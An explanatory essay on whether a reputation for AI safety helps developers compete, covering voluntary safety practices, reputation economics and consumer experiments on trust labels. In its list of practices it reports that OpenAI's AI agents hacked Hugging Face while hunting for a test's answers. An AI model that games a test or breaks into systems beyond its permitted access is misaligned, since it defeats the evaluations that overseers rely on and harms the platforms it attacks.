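# How a reputation for AI safety can help firms compete internationally

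## What it means to lead on AI safety, and why firms expect to gain

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, or build products such as driverless cars on it, sometimes take safety precautions that no law requires. They may test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, or withhold it from most customers until better safeguards are ready. These voluntary practices take money and time, and a less careful rival may reach the market first. Some firms still expect to gain because they think customers, staff, investors and governments form a view of how carefully each firm works, known as its safety reputation. They expect a firm with a better reputation to sell more, hire better people and suffer less when something goes wrong. In their view, a good reputation can repay what it costs to earn, even when foreign competitors spend less on safety.

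Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, has made the claim most openly. Its founders left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at the end of 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a public statement of company values, describes a duty to build secure systems and adds that "the market agrees". According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), chief executive Dario Amodei argued in late 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same kind of model to avoid disaster.

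Two months later Amodei sounded less sure, telling an interviewer that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and made things "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff" (Fortune, 2026). Both statements can be true, because care over safety may attract some customers and put off others, or hurt business now and help it later. Both also come from an executive with a product to sell, which is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

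### Six practices

Most of the examples below come from Anthropic because it has advertised them the most. Other frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) do many of the same things.

- Testing before release: Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022 and kept it back for more internal safety tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT some three months later, as TIME reported in a 2024 profile.
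- A published safety framework: this is a policy that ties safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, copies the idea of biosafety levels. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, Amodei described the third level as a model that could let an unskilled person do weapons work that now takes something like a doctorate in virology. At that level Anthropic must train the model to refuse such help and must protect it against theft.
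- Restricted or staged release: Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at breaking into software, in February 2026. Until June only a small group of partners in cyber defence could use them, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.
- Safeguards against misuse: Anthropic's models block requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei says the filters are strict enough that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.
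- Outside evaluation: Anthropic lets government AI safety institutes test its models.
- Incident reporting: on July 21, 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, while hunting for the answers to a test. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* lists this among several such disclosures by leading developers since July.

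Voluntary safety practices can become compulsory over time. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A developer can hardly earn special credit for doing what its rivals must also do.

### Safety, use limits and privacy

People often say "safety" when they mean use limits or data privacy. System safety concerns the model itself. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) defines safe development as building systems "that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". Use limits are a firm's decisions about which customers it will serve and for what purposes. Data privacy concerns what a firm does with the text and files that customers send it.

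At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei distinguished making models predictable from the question of how people and states use them. A developer may test a model thoroughly and still refuse to let an army use it. Safeguards against misuse involve both, since a model that refuses to help with a pathogen has a limit on its use built in.

City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* recounts that in February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened Anthropic's Pentagon contracts because the company restricted the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. The dispute was about permitted uses, not how well Anthropic had tested the model. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* relays an Axios report that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company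 refused to give way. Atlas Daily is a weak source, but if the report is right, consumers rewarded a use limit at about the time that Anthropic loosened its safety framework, and the loosening did not put them off. The downloads are therefore poor evidence that consumers would reward more careful testing.

Privacy can conflict with safety. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. It did so for safety. Some attackers steal business customers' login details, and according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), such theft is hard to detect unless someone can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

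Business customers disliked the rule. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Restricts Staff's Use Of Claude Fable 5 Over Data Concerns*, a Reuters story that drew on The Verge. Anthropic came to list the rule as a risk to its business, particularly if other developers promised to keep no data. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI made that promise in August. Within a month, Anthropic announced a replacement that it had worked out with more than 100 customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the replacement is free of charge. Customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but on storage they control. Anthropic occasionally runs 15-minute checks for signs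 of a cyberattack. If its software finds one, Anthropic receives an alert but cannot open the data.

Anthropic lost goodwill among business customers, the group Amodei expected safety to win over, because of a measure it adopted for safety. When a company asks for an AI supplier it can trust, it may only mean that it wants its documents kept private.

### Who could reward a careful firm

In an early written case for the incentive, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what the companies stood to gain from each kind of research. They wrote that a company with a better reputation for safe development will probably find it easier to attract the best talent and the most customers. Safe development might also limit the damage to a company's reputation from a large-scale accident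 or misuse. They added that safety research can help a company comply with regulation and make its products more useful. Training a model on human ratings, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. A firm can therefore profit from some safety work even if outsiders never learn about it.

Delaney and colleagues offer thin support for the point about reputation. They cite surveys in which majorities worry about AI and favour safety efforts, but people with these views won't necessarily buy from safer firms. Their count of papers is more informative. Better human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers. Only one paper built small demonstrations of deceptive AI to study them, and none dealt specifically with dangers from AI systems interacting with one another. Feedback training keeps today's chatbots from insulting their users, which saves companies embarrassment.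 Delaney and colleagues judged that some methods for supervising far more capable systems bring a smaller reputational benefit because they are too early in development to help with current products. If reputation drives safety work, it seems to lead firms to work first on harms that outsiders would notice.

Six groups could reward a firm for its reputation for safety, including consumers, business customers and insurers. Consumers could choose its app, and businesses could sign contracts with it. Businesses have more to fear than consumers from a model that misbehaves, because their own clients will blame them for it. In mid-2025, businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs*. An insurer that covers AI accidents could charge a careful firm less, if it can tell which firms are careful.

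Skilled staff can choose their employers, and individual cases show that a reputation for safety affects their choice. The State of AI reports that Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later resigned, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, also quit that year over the dangers of AI. People attracted by a firm's reputation for safety are probably the quickest to leave when they stop believing in it.

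Anthropic has given investors a more sober version of the claim. The company, which listed its shares in November 2026, is a public benefit corporation and must by law weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It presented this structure as consistent with its commitment to safety on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that an earlier draft of the prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" and described its returns as unclear. Although companies list every risk their lawyers can think of in a prospectus, they are legally accountable for what they write there, as they are not for a values statement. The admission about unclear returns therefore deserves more weight than the line about the market.

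Governments can reward a careful firm by buying from it, admitting it to their markets or writing its practices into law, but they can also punish it. According to Observer's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Charts Leaner A.I. Strategy* (2026), the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI took over the contract that Anthropic had given up.

### Races to the top and to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, firms cut precautions because each fears losing to a rival that has already cut them. Competition can instead push firms to add precautions, in a race to the top, when customers, staff or governments have come to expect what the most careful firm already does.

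Anthropic popularised the phrase "race to the top" in AI. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that the company aimed to lead by example (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). At the hearing, he called Anthropic's safety measures a step forward in "a race to the top on safety". That November he extended the idea to governments, saying that companies and countries would build on one another's safety frameworks (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In 2024 he told TIME that Anthropic's promises would press competitors to make similar ones and eventually inspire binding regulation. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies.

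The phrase covers two mechanisms. In Anthropic's statement of values, developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", so the pressure comes from buyers. In the account Amodei gave TIME, it comes first from example and then from law. Only the first mechanism requires safety to be profitable, since a firm could set an example that every rival copies and still lose money.

In October 2026, Amodei wrote in a public reply to a critic that the strategy works only if the company practising it is at the frontier. That gives even a safety-minded firm a reason to keep pace with its competitors, which can pull its safety standards down. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to halt work on any model that crossed certain risk thresholds. In February 2026 it dropped the promise for cases where a competitor had already released a similar model, City AM reported. Jared Kaplan, its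 chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

Yet Anthropic also had its first Mythos-class models that February but kept them off general sale until June. Amodei told the critic that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Competition can affect different practices in different ways, since within one season Anthropic loosened one precaution because of its rivals and kept another despite them.

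### Who is competing at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American AI developers. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, and credited Anthropic's early focus on business customers. Axios also warned that the lead might not last, because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI. The warning was fair, since Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's newsletter on the prospectus. The American firms also target different users. Personal tasks make up more than 70% of ChatGPT use, according to Observer, while Anthropic has concentrated on businesses and programmers.

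The main foreign challenge comes from China. In 2025 Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the American leaders, and called this worrying. The best Chinese models now trail the best American ones by some months and often cost less. In October 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class.

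Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. This limits the safety practices available to these developers. They can test a model before publishing it, but afterwards they cannot withdraw it or monitor for misuse on machines they do not own.

Other firms build products on these models, as the coding company Cursor did with Claude in 2025. They can rent an American model, download a Chinese one or combine the two, and many of them work in countries with no frontier developer. Much of what a developer can gain abroad from a reputation for safety depends on which models these firms choose, and they do not automatically choose the more careful developer's. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, for example, keeps its data to itself, while Anthropic's business customers had to negotiate for months to get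 that degree of privacy.

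## The economics: when honesty about safety is worth more than cutting corners

A company choosing between two AI models can compare their prices and try both on its own documents, but it cannot see how hard either developer looked for dangerous behaviour before release. It may use the product for years without finding out. So it has to rely on the developers' reputations, which makes sense only if a developer stands to lose something by skimping on safety testing.

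Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined what makes sellers keep their promises when no court enforces them. They assumed that managers want money and place no value on honesty. Before purchase, buyers can check only that a product meets some minimum quality. They must take anything better on trust, and their only sanction is to stop buying.

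Under these assumptions, ordinary competition makes trust impossible. Competition pushes the price of a good product down to what it costs to make, so an honest firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing if its customers leave. It would make more money by selling a minimum-quality product once at the good product's price. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for more than minimum quality, and nobody makes the good product, even though buyers want it and would cover its cost. Klein and Leffler found that this result holds even if every buyer hears of a fraud by the next period.

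A price that stays above cost helps keep a firm honest, because the firm then has future profits to lose. Klein and Leffler call the extra that customers pay "protection money". They found the idea in Adam Smith, who attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the value of the metal that customers entrusted to them.

### How large the margin must be

Suppose a firm promises its customers a safe product and earns a margin of m per period after paying for all the care it promised. If it secretly cuts corners, it saves D per period and earns m + D. In each period, outsiders have a chance d of discovering this, and from then on the firm sells nothing. The interest rate is r, so a dollar due next period is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today.

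A careful firm collects m in every period forever. Today that income is worth m + m/(1 + r) + m/(1 + r)² + …, which adds up to m(1 + r)/r.

A careless firm collects m + D this period, and the same again next period only if nobody has caught it, which has probability 1 − d. Each term of the discounted sum is therefore (1 − d)/(1 + r) times the previous one, and the total is (m + D)(1 + r)/(r + d).

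Care pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Dropping the factor (1 + r) from both sides leaves

m/r ≥ (m + D)/(r + d)

Multiplying out puts rm on both sides. It cancels, and what remains is md ≥ rD, or

**m ≥ rD/d**

The same condition can be written D ≤ d × m/r, where D is what the firm saves by skimping for one period, d is the chance of getting caught, and m/r is the value today of all the later sales it would lose.

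Suppose D is $10 million a year and r is 10%. If cheating is always discovered after one period, d is 1 and the firm needs a margin of only $1 million a year. At that margin the careful firm is worth $11 million, while the careless firm collects $11 million once and then closes, so cheating gains it nothing. If d is 0.1, the required margin is $10 million a year. If d is 0.02, meaning a firm could expect to cheat undetected for fifty years, the required margin is $50 million a year.

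That last figure is a problem for anyone who hopes the market will reward safety. To be confident that the firm is taking the precautions, customers must pay the 10 they cost plus a further 50 every year. Klein and Leffler saw that buyers may find such a price too high, in which case nobody would pay enough for the firm to be trusted.

### Where the terms come from

In the simplest case, buyers discover a cut in quality after one period. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) showed that good products must sell above cost to stop sellers from cutting quality and pocketing the gain before buyers notice. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, already derived the premium as rD, the interest rate r times the cost saving D.

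The detection term d extends that basic case. Klein and Leffler only remark in a footnote that the premium must rise when buyers communicate badly. In the working paper, Shapiro allowed for a chance that true quality stays hidden, which gives the same premium as rD/d. He used a safety feature as an example of something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase.

Neither original model has a term for turnover. In a fast-moving industry a good name can become worthless for reasons unconnected with conduct, for instance because a new technology replaces the product. Let h be the chance of this between one period and the next. A careful firm now reaches the next period with probability 1 − h, and its future sales are worth m(1 − h)/(r + h) instead of m/r. Putting that in place of m/r in the second form of the condition gives

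**m ≥ D(r + h)/(d(1 − h))**

With h at 0.2 and d at 0.1, the required margin rises from 10 to 37.5. The table uses D = 10 and r = 10% throughout.

| Chance of discovery per period (d) | Margin needed, stable market (h = 0) | Margin needed, market turns over (h = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 37.5 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 187.5 |

A one-in-five chance of turnover may be too high for AI, because h covers only changes that make a developer's reputation worthless, and falling behind for a season does not do that. But even a modest h matters, because it appears beside r in the condition and acts much like a higher interest rate. Poor detection then magnifies their combined effect. Outside evaluation and disclosure rules are meant to raise d, and they would help most in the bottom row.

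### What else moves the threshold

Klein and Leffler define the margin m as the price minus only those costs that the firm could recover if it stopped selling. A developer can't recover money already spent on training an AI model, so it can report a loss and still have a large m to protect. The margin also need not come from safety. A firm that charges more because its AI model writes better code will lose that income too if a scandal drives its customers away. But a cheaper rival, foreign or domestic, that forces prices down reduces what a careful firm has to lose.

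Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting its sales to grow needs a smaller premium, since more of its profits lie in the future. If margins grow by 5% a period, the required margin at d = 0.1 falls from 10 to a little under 5. AI companies have been growing much faster than that, which is probably the best reason to think their incentive is stronger than the table implies.

A known end date removes a firm's incentive to stay honest. In its last period the firm has no later sales to lose, so it cheats whatever its profit margin, and buyers who know this pay only for minimum quality. The same reasoning then applies to the period before, and so on back to the start, so no premium is enough to prevent cheating. Klein and Leffler add that this happens only if everyone knows the date. If buyers know only that the firm will close some day, a premium can still work. An AI developer that expected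 one company to win the whole market by 2030 would be uncomfortably close to having a known end date.

Slow discovery also raises the premium, and raises it more when the delay is certain. In the 1980 paper, Shapiro worked out the premium when buyers always learn the truth after a fixed number of periods. For a lag of ten periods, with D = 10 and r = 10%, it is about 16. If a firm instead faces a one-in-ten chance of exposure every period, exposure also takes ten periods on average, but the premium needed is only 10, because exposure might come at once. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) concluded more generally that because a reputation rewards quality only after a delay, sellers who choose their quality once and for all will set it lower than they would if buyers could see it.

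AI customers pay by the month or by the query and can leave at any moment, but this does not by itself lower the premium for safety. Both theories predict a lower premium for goods that people buy often, because frequent buyers discover poor quality sooner. A customer who uses a chatbot daily will soon notice that it invents facts. If the developer skipped testing whether the chatbot would help with weapons, daily use won't reveal it. That comes out through an accident, a leak or an audit. Counting in months instead of years divides both r and d by twelve, so r/d stays the same.

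The law can lower the premium by requiring a minimum level of care. D is the gap between the care a firm promised and the least it can get away with, so if regulators require half of the precautions, D falls from 10 to 5 and every figure in the table halves. Shapiro studied minimum quality standards for this reason, and found that the best standard removes from the market some products that some people would like to buy. A law such as California's SB 53 may reduce the credit a careful developer gets for its precautions, but it also lowers the premium needed to make the developer's remaining promises credible.

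Klein and Leffler also consider a danger that the simple condition leaves out, which is that a cheating firm can expand and sell as much of the shoddy product as possible before anyone notices. At an interest rate of 5%, some premium is high enough to deter cheating as long as cheating does not raise output by more than about twenty times. Makers of hamburgers or washing machines would struggle to expand that much, but an issuer of paper money could do so easily because printing it costs almost nothing. Klein and Leffler give this as a reason why governments usually supply money. AI falls somewhere between, since copying a trained model is nearly free but running it for more customers takes more chips.

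All of this assumes that customers know whose product failed. If they cannot tell firms apart, a careless firm bears only part of the damage from its failures, and the rest falls on its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, argues that AI developers that take fewer precautions benefit from their competitors' higher standards when customers judge the industry more readily than individual products.

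Shapiro's working paper suggests that a firm is unlikely to get rich by building a reputation. A newcomer has no reputation, so it must sell a good product at the price of a poor one until buyers learn its quality. With d = 1, it loses 10 in the first period and then earns 1 in each later one, which at 10% interest is worth exactly 10. The margin is therefore a normal return on what the firm spent to build its reputation, although it looks like profit in the accounts. If Shapiro is right, a developer that earns more than a normal return from a safety reputation over its whole life has some other advantage, such as having built the reputation before it was expensive to do so.

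### When the customer bears the cost

In the argument so far, customers pay a margin because they cannot see how safe a product is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a case where they can, and works out how much safety they would buy.

In Tsoy's game, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency rather than the provider suffers the lost goodwill or the fine. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then bargains with the provider over the fee, adds safety training of its own if it wishes, and decides how much to sell.

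A business will pay more for a safer AI model because it expects fewer accidents and so higher profits. The business and the provider bargain over that gain, so the provider's fee rises with safety even though accidents cost the provider nothing directly. Amodei had this mechanism in mind when he said that businesses want models they can control. However, the businesses in Tsoy's game know how safe the AI model is when they bargain, so Tsoy shows why they would want safety but not how they would recognise it.

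When these businesses compete, one with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Those sales are not a gain for the industry as a whole, so each business spends more on safety than the industry would choose if it acted as one. For five businesses whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that one business's gain from a small cost saving is 2.3 times the industry's gain.

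But more competitors also mean fewer sales for each firm, so each gains less from making every sale safer. By the same formulas, that gain falls by more than half as the number of businesses rises from two to ten. The provider's own spending rises, since one improvement to the AI model serves every customer. Total safety spending can therefore fall when a small market gains competitors and rise when a large one does. Tsoy's result doesn't show that competition among customers always makes AI safer.

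The provider also spends less on safety than its customers would like, because it collects only a share of what that work is worth to them. The customers might gladly pay for more if they bargained together, but each bargains alone and hopes to benefit from what the others pay for. The provider spends more on safety when it charges by subscription instead of by the amount of text processed, because a fee that rises with use discourages use.

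For firms facing foreign competition, the most interesting part of Tsoy's paper is a short appendix on rival providers and open-weight models. An alternative gives each business bargaining power, so fees fall, but in Tsoy's equations the provider supplies the same amount of safety. Cheap rivals would then reduce a careful developer's profits without making care a mistake. I would not rely on this result, because it requires that customers find it hard to switch. If they can switch freely, the providers compete until they earn nothing from serving customers and leave the market. Tsoy leaves a fuller account of competing providers to future work.

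Tsoy states other limits that matter as much. The analysis covers errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as a developer collects more training data. It leaves out catastrophic risks, and it assumes that the businesses are all alike and that none drives another out of the market.

### Harm to people who are not customers

A travel agency pays for a safer chatbot because it loses when the chatbot errs, but it has no such reason to pay for an AI model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Many of the harms people fear most from AI are externalities, meaning they fall on neither the seller nor the buyer.

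The margin condition depends on customers leaving when they learn that what they bought was worse than promised. If a firm skimped only on protecting outsiders, the product works as well as it ever did, and customers who think only of themselves will stay. The firm then saves D every period and loses nothing, however large its margin. This is true even if discovery is certain, so better detection, the remedy for every case in the table, doesn't help.

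Real customers are less selfish than this, and some fear being embarrassed by a disgraced supplier. Suppose discovery costs the firm a share s of its sales instead of all of them. Skimping then puts only that share of its future profit at risk, and the required margin rises to rD/(ds). If one customer in five leaves, the margin needed at d = 0.1 rises from 10 to 50.

Evidence from other industries suggests that s is small when the victims are strangers. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 penalties that British financial regulators announced between 2001 and early 2011. Regulators at the time kept each investigation secret until it ended and then published the finding and the fine together, which suited the study. Armour and colleagues compared each firm's share price over three days with the price predicted from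 the rest of the market. Shares fell by an average of 2.62% relative to that prediction in the 26 cases where the firm had wronged its customers or investors. They rose by an average of 0.24% in the 14 cases where the victims were third parties, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Fourteen cases is a small sample, and half of them were failures to report transactions properly, which are unlikely to make customers close their accounts. A death would surely drive away more of them. But pollution also has victims, and the pattern there is similar. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their fines and other legal costs, so reputation explains little of the loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) found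 the same with more recent data.

Even the 2.62% loss was far smaller than in the theory, where a firm that cheats its customers loses every later sale. It was still nearly nine times the average fine, so reputation did matter.

Some AI dangers, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, would harm the model's customers along with everyone else. But one customer's contract with a safer firm barely changes the odds, and nearly all the protection goes to other people, so each customer has a reason to let somebody else pay for it. This fits Amodei's complaint that rivals use Anthropic's biological filters as a selling point against it, since the filters protect everyone but inconvenience the buyer.

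The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly states that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In the condition, delay lengthens the lag before customers react, a harm that is hard to trace lowers d, and a diffuse harm lowers s because no single buyer suffers enough of it to leave. The condition does not include the size of the harm. A firm weighs D against its own future profits, so the result is the same whether cutting a corner could cost strangers a thousand dollars or kill them.

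Fines and liability can make a firm's losses reflect the size of the harm it causes. A VoxEU column on the British study concludes that regulators should penalise wrongs against third parties much more heavily than wrongs against customers, because the market punishes only the latter. Tsoy's analysis suggests how such rules could affect AI. If the law merely moves existing liability from the businesses to the provider, the provider passes it back through higher fees and spends exactly as much on safety as before. New liability for harms that nobody in the chain was paying for raises safety spending if more training can prevent the accidents. If it can't, the new liability mostly makes everyone poorer, and safety spending can fall.

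## Whether customers choose and pay for safer AI

A firm recovers the cost of making its AI safer only if enough customers prefer its product, pay more for it, or leave a competitor that proves careless. Few customers can judge an AI model's safety themselves, so most experiments on the subject test labels showing that independent experts have checked the product. People like these labels, but it is much harder to say whether they would pay for what the labels certify.

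### What a label can do

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional AI products. In the first, 128 people, most of them living in Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decided whom to interview. Half of them also saw a label for "trustworthy AI" and a short explanation of it. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about trusting and using such systems, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The label raised people's intention to use the system by 1.10 points, their belief that MyJob was competent by 0.95, and their belief that it cared about their interests by 0.84. Once the analysis accounted for trust, the label had no significant further effect on intention, so it seems to work by making people trust the product.

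The second experiment repeated the first with 232 people and added a label that listed seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. The plain label raised intention by 2.21 points and the detailed one by 2.46. The plain label's effect was twice as large as in the first experiment, even though the product and the recruitment method (social media and direct messages) were the same, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact sizes.

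The third experiment deserves more weight because its 846 participants resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, but it found a smaller effect. People who saw the detailed label scored 4.04 on intention to use, against 3.40 for those who did not. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, the label moved the average person from slightly unwilling to neutral. The comparison also favoured the label, because the other group read a notice that the product had not received one, and shoppers seldom see such a notice.

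Each person in the third experiment also rated a second product, which never had a label. People who saw a label on the first product scored their intention to use the second at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among people who saw no labels. Certification would therefore make a firm's own product look better and its uncertified competitors' products look worse. Those competitors would then have a strong reason to get certified too, and the label would stop distinguishing between firms once they all did.

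An earlier study suggests that labels matter more where mistakes do more harm. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss residents to pick one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or loan approval, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. People rated both from 0 to 100, learned about a label, and then rated both again, assuming the AI had earned it.

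| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The gains are larger in the high-stakes cases, but the low-stakes ratings started higher and had less room to rise. People who rate the same thing before and after seeing a label can also guess what the researchers expect. De Almeida and colleagues avoided both problems in their third experiment by giving each person either high-stakes or low-stakes products and comparing people who saw a label with people who did not. They found that the stakes made no difference to the label's effect. Their design is the better test, so the extra reward in high-stakes markets looks doubtful. People say they want labels more in those markets, though. Among the Swiss respondents, 63% preferred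 the label on the high-stakes use and 22% on the low-stakes one.

The Swiss label, which already existed, covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Only 55% of respondents agreed that it addressed their concerns, and some of the 12 people the researchers interviewed separately wanted a measure of how often the AI was right. The label also does not cover whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The label experiments show that people respond to a third party's assurance, whether or not the certificate deserves their trust, but they do not test whether people value the precautions that frontier developers advertise.

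### What patients wanted to know

A study of medical AI, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, came closer to separating safety work from other kinds of assurance. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues recruited 340 American patients from a registry of research volunteers and showed them information labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, chose which version of the app they would trust more and which they would rather use. The labels differed in eight ways, and the table gives the effect of each in percentage points.

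| Information on the label | Effect on trust | Effect on choosing to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has approved the app | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Accuracy is high instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| The patient's own clinician checks the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| The app improves on usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing is opt-in instead of opt-out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Medical experts endorse it | 7.3 | 9.0 |
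| The developer tested it on outside data, not just its own | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| The company looks for faults in advance instead of reacting to them | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The estimate in the last row is indistinguishable from zero: patients treated companies that look for faults the same as companies that wait for complaints. That row most resembles a voluntary safety practice, since careful companies look for faults before anyone complains.

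The rows are not quite comparable, because only some labels mentioned a regulator's approval, while every label described some kind of safety auditing. Patients may care a good deal whether a company checks for faults but very little how it does so. That would still make it hard for a firm to stand out, because its competitors will also say that they check. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked patients to rate labels one at a time. The top four items again mattered most, and safety management mattered less.

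Patients gave a lot of credit to a regulator's approval and none to proactive auditing, although approval involves much of the same work, done or at least reviewed by someone who can judge it. This may mean that most customers want the result from somebody they recognise, rather than a developer's long account of its testing. However, a regulator gives the same approval to every company that meets its standard.

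### Putting a price on it

People's intention to use a product doesn't show how much they would pay for it. To put a price on a feature, researchers ask people to choose between products that differ in both the feature and the price, then calculate the discount that would make up for losing the feature.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to make six choices each between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of neither. Adding a dollar to the monthly price made users about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise that no human would read their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely. The promise was therefore worth an estimated $11.20 a month to users. They valued answers free of sponsored content at $6.46 and a promise not to train the model on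 their conversations at $2.97.

These figures are about privacy and advertising, but they also bear on safety. When a developer's software flags a conversation as a possible attempt at a cyberattack, an employee often reads it. People would pay more to avoid having an employee read their conversations than to avoid anything else in the experiment, and the amount rose from $9.45 for tasks they considered harmless to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. This precaution may therefore make a careful developer's product less appealing to consumers.

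The dollar amounts are not market prices, as Zou acknowledges, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) suggests how rough such figures are. It asked people what they would pay for AI help with various parts of life, and the highest median was $8.99 a month, for workplace and professional support. It is hard to believe that people would pay less than nine dollars for an assistant that does their office work and more than eleven to keep its work private. The lowest median was $2, for mental health and emotional support, one of the uses where a bad answer could do the most damage.

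The same survey found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay something each month (odds ratio 1.52). Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear effect on how much. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so applying the result to a single company is speculative. If it does apply, a good safety reputation would bring in more subscribers at the ordinary price but would not let a firm charge more. That could be enough to keep the firm honest, because its incentive to be honest comes from its total profit from staying in business, and extra customers add to that too.

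Other experiments on demand for AI have also left out system safety. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, found in a sample of 1,989 Americans that privacy affects demand and that interest rises sharply when the service is free. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an American experiment with about 5,000 people making ten choices each. The registry entry gives no results, and the features it names are provider type, performance, access conditions and monthly fee. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, planned to ask 2,310 students in six European countries to choose between plans that differ in features such as accuracy, privacy and usage limits, but not in how carefully the developer tested the model.

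None of these experiments shows whether customers would pay the margin that gives a firm reason to keep its safety promises. This is a serious gap because that margin can easily match or exceed the cost of the precautions.

### Saying and paying

Customers will probably buy safer AI less often than they say they would in surveys. Survey respondents don't have to pay for what they choose, and they focus on the label they are rating more than people do when downloading an app, who are mostly thinking about the task. Respondents also receive information that customers would otherwise have to find themselves.

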